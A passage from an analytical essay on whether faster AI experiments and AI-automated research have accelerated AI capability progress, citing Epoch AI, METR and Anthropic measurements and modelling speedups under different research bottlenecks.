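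Nathan Lambert, who trains openly released language models, doubts that faster experiments matter so much. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI eventually makes research at least a hundred times as fast. Lambert argued that such speedups would require computing efficiency and coding to be the only limits on research, but researchers also rely on examining data, building intuition and launching large runs on a hunch. In one of Lambert's projects, a small dataset meant to teach models to follow instructions also improved their mathematics, which nobody had been trying to do. Lambert also expected companies to reserve most of their scarce compute for methods they already know will improve the next model.

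Some of Lambert's argument is compatible with a large benefit from faster runs. Faster runs also help with data research, and a lucky discovery is more likely in a hundred experiments than in ten. Lambert's stronger point is that automated experiments tend to optimize for a narrow, measurable score. A faster search for higher scores may not produce ideas such as training models to reason at length. Lambert also predicted no obvious acceleration, but later measurements contradict this for programming and mathematics.

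Forecasters who disagree about bottlenecks can still give similar odds. Anson Ho estimates a 15% chance of a software intelligence explosion and Davidson estimates 10–40%, so both consider it a real possibility but less likely than not.

### Whether progress has already accelerated

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, at least where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the team fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

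Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the results do not give a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. Still, the acceleration may be much weaker outside the skills that companies train most heavily.

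Even the date when AI progress sped up is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on Epoch's index, where the rate rose by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, where it rose by 40%. The first reasoning models appeared between those dates, in September 2024.

Anthropic's own results show how much one model can change such an estimate. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company fitted trends to an index of its models' capabilities and tried placing a break at different releases:

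| Break in the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
| At Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the older trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for Mythos Preview's advance and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether faster experiments contributed.

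METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff, internal data and the scores of unreleased models. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October.

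This comes closest to separating the causes, but AI can help by writing code, finding faults and making training programs faster. So even if the 80% figure were firm, we could not tell from it how much of the speedup came from shorter runs.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from about 1% early in 2026, measures who does the work, not how fast the work produces better models. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. A comment on Redwood Research's blog adds that such shares don't reflect how AI changes what a company works on. If AI makes a task so easy that staff do ten times as much of it, AI's share of the work rises even if the extra work has little value.

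None of this evidence isolates the effect of faster experiments, because from 2024 to 2026 companies also hired more people, bought more and faster chips, put much more compute into reinforcement learning, let models write longer answers and gave researchers coding agents. Any of these changes could alter a capability trend, and some depend on the others. For example, faster pipelines made the larger reinforcement-learning runs more practical, so even a perfect record of spending would not show which of the two caused an improvement.

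### What a forecaster can track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several would help in forecasting AI capabilities, including yearly gains in compute efficiency, how companies divide compute between activities, how many researchers they have, and how those researchers spend their time. The paper recommends that companies report efficiency separately for training and for running models. The figure for running models matters most for forecasts like Tadepalli's.

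None of the 14 directly measures how long an experiment or a research cycle takes. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their current generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that estimating returns to research requires knowing how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

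Together, these figures would show where efficiency gains go. If each experiment uses less compute and researchers finish more of them, the savings are speeding up research. If efficiency improves but run times stay the same, companies are probably making the runs larger. If researchers run more experiments and finish each one faster, but efficiency at a fixed capability improves no faster than before, the extra experiments may be yielding few useful findings.

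A company could also test the effect directly by giving a faster training system to half of its teams, chosen at random, while all teams keep the same GPUs and staff. After six months, it would count how many findings from each group hold up in a large run. Findings might spread between the groups, which would hide part of the effect.

Until such data exist, a forecaster can work out what a speedup would mean under different assumptions. Suppose all of a company's experiments take half as long on the same GPUs, and the company keeps its experiments the same size. Suppose also that this speedup is in addition to the usual trend, in which research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold and training compute grows fivefold. The company would then reach a given capability sooner, but by less time than its algorithms are ahead of the trend, because the speedup doesn't affect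 growth in compute.

| What limits research | Research becomes | Eventual lead in algorithms | Eventual lead in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly labour (experiments have 10% of the weight) | 1.06 times as fast | 1 month | 10 days |
| The length of the cycle, with runs taking up 30% of it | 1.18 | 2 months | 4 weeks |
| Labour and experiments equally | 1.38 | 4.5 months | 8 weeks |
| Mostly experiments (90% of the weight) | 1.85 | 8.5 months | 3.5 months |

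The rows on labour and experiments use the two-input formula with ρ = −0.4. The leads build up gradually, with more than half of each lead accumulating in the first year. They would be shorter if experiment compute also kept growing quickly, because the laboratories would then have caught up with the extra research sooner. If the same method reduces the compute needed to train the next large model, the one-off jump adds to these leads.

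Other assumptions lead to smaller changes. If the speedup is already part of the trend, the forecast should not change. If the company halved its run times by using twice as many GPUs per run, it cannot complete more experiments than before, and only work in which each experiment depends on the last gets faster. A speedup limited to reinforcement learning also has a smaller effect, because the company's other experiments take as long as before.

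The same speedup would matter more if AI already did all the research on fixed hardware. Research 1.38 times as fast would then reach every later level of software efficiency in 28% less time, whatever the value of r. The five doublings would take about 530 days instead of 728 at r = 0.8, and they would take about 290 days instead of 402 at r = 1.2. A forecaster who expects full automation soon should therefore give more weight to run times than one who expects people to keep doing much of the research.
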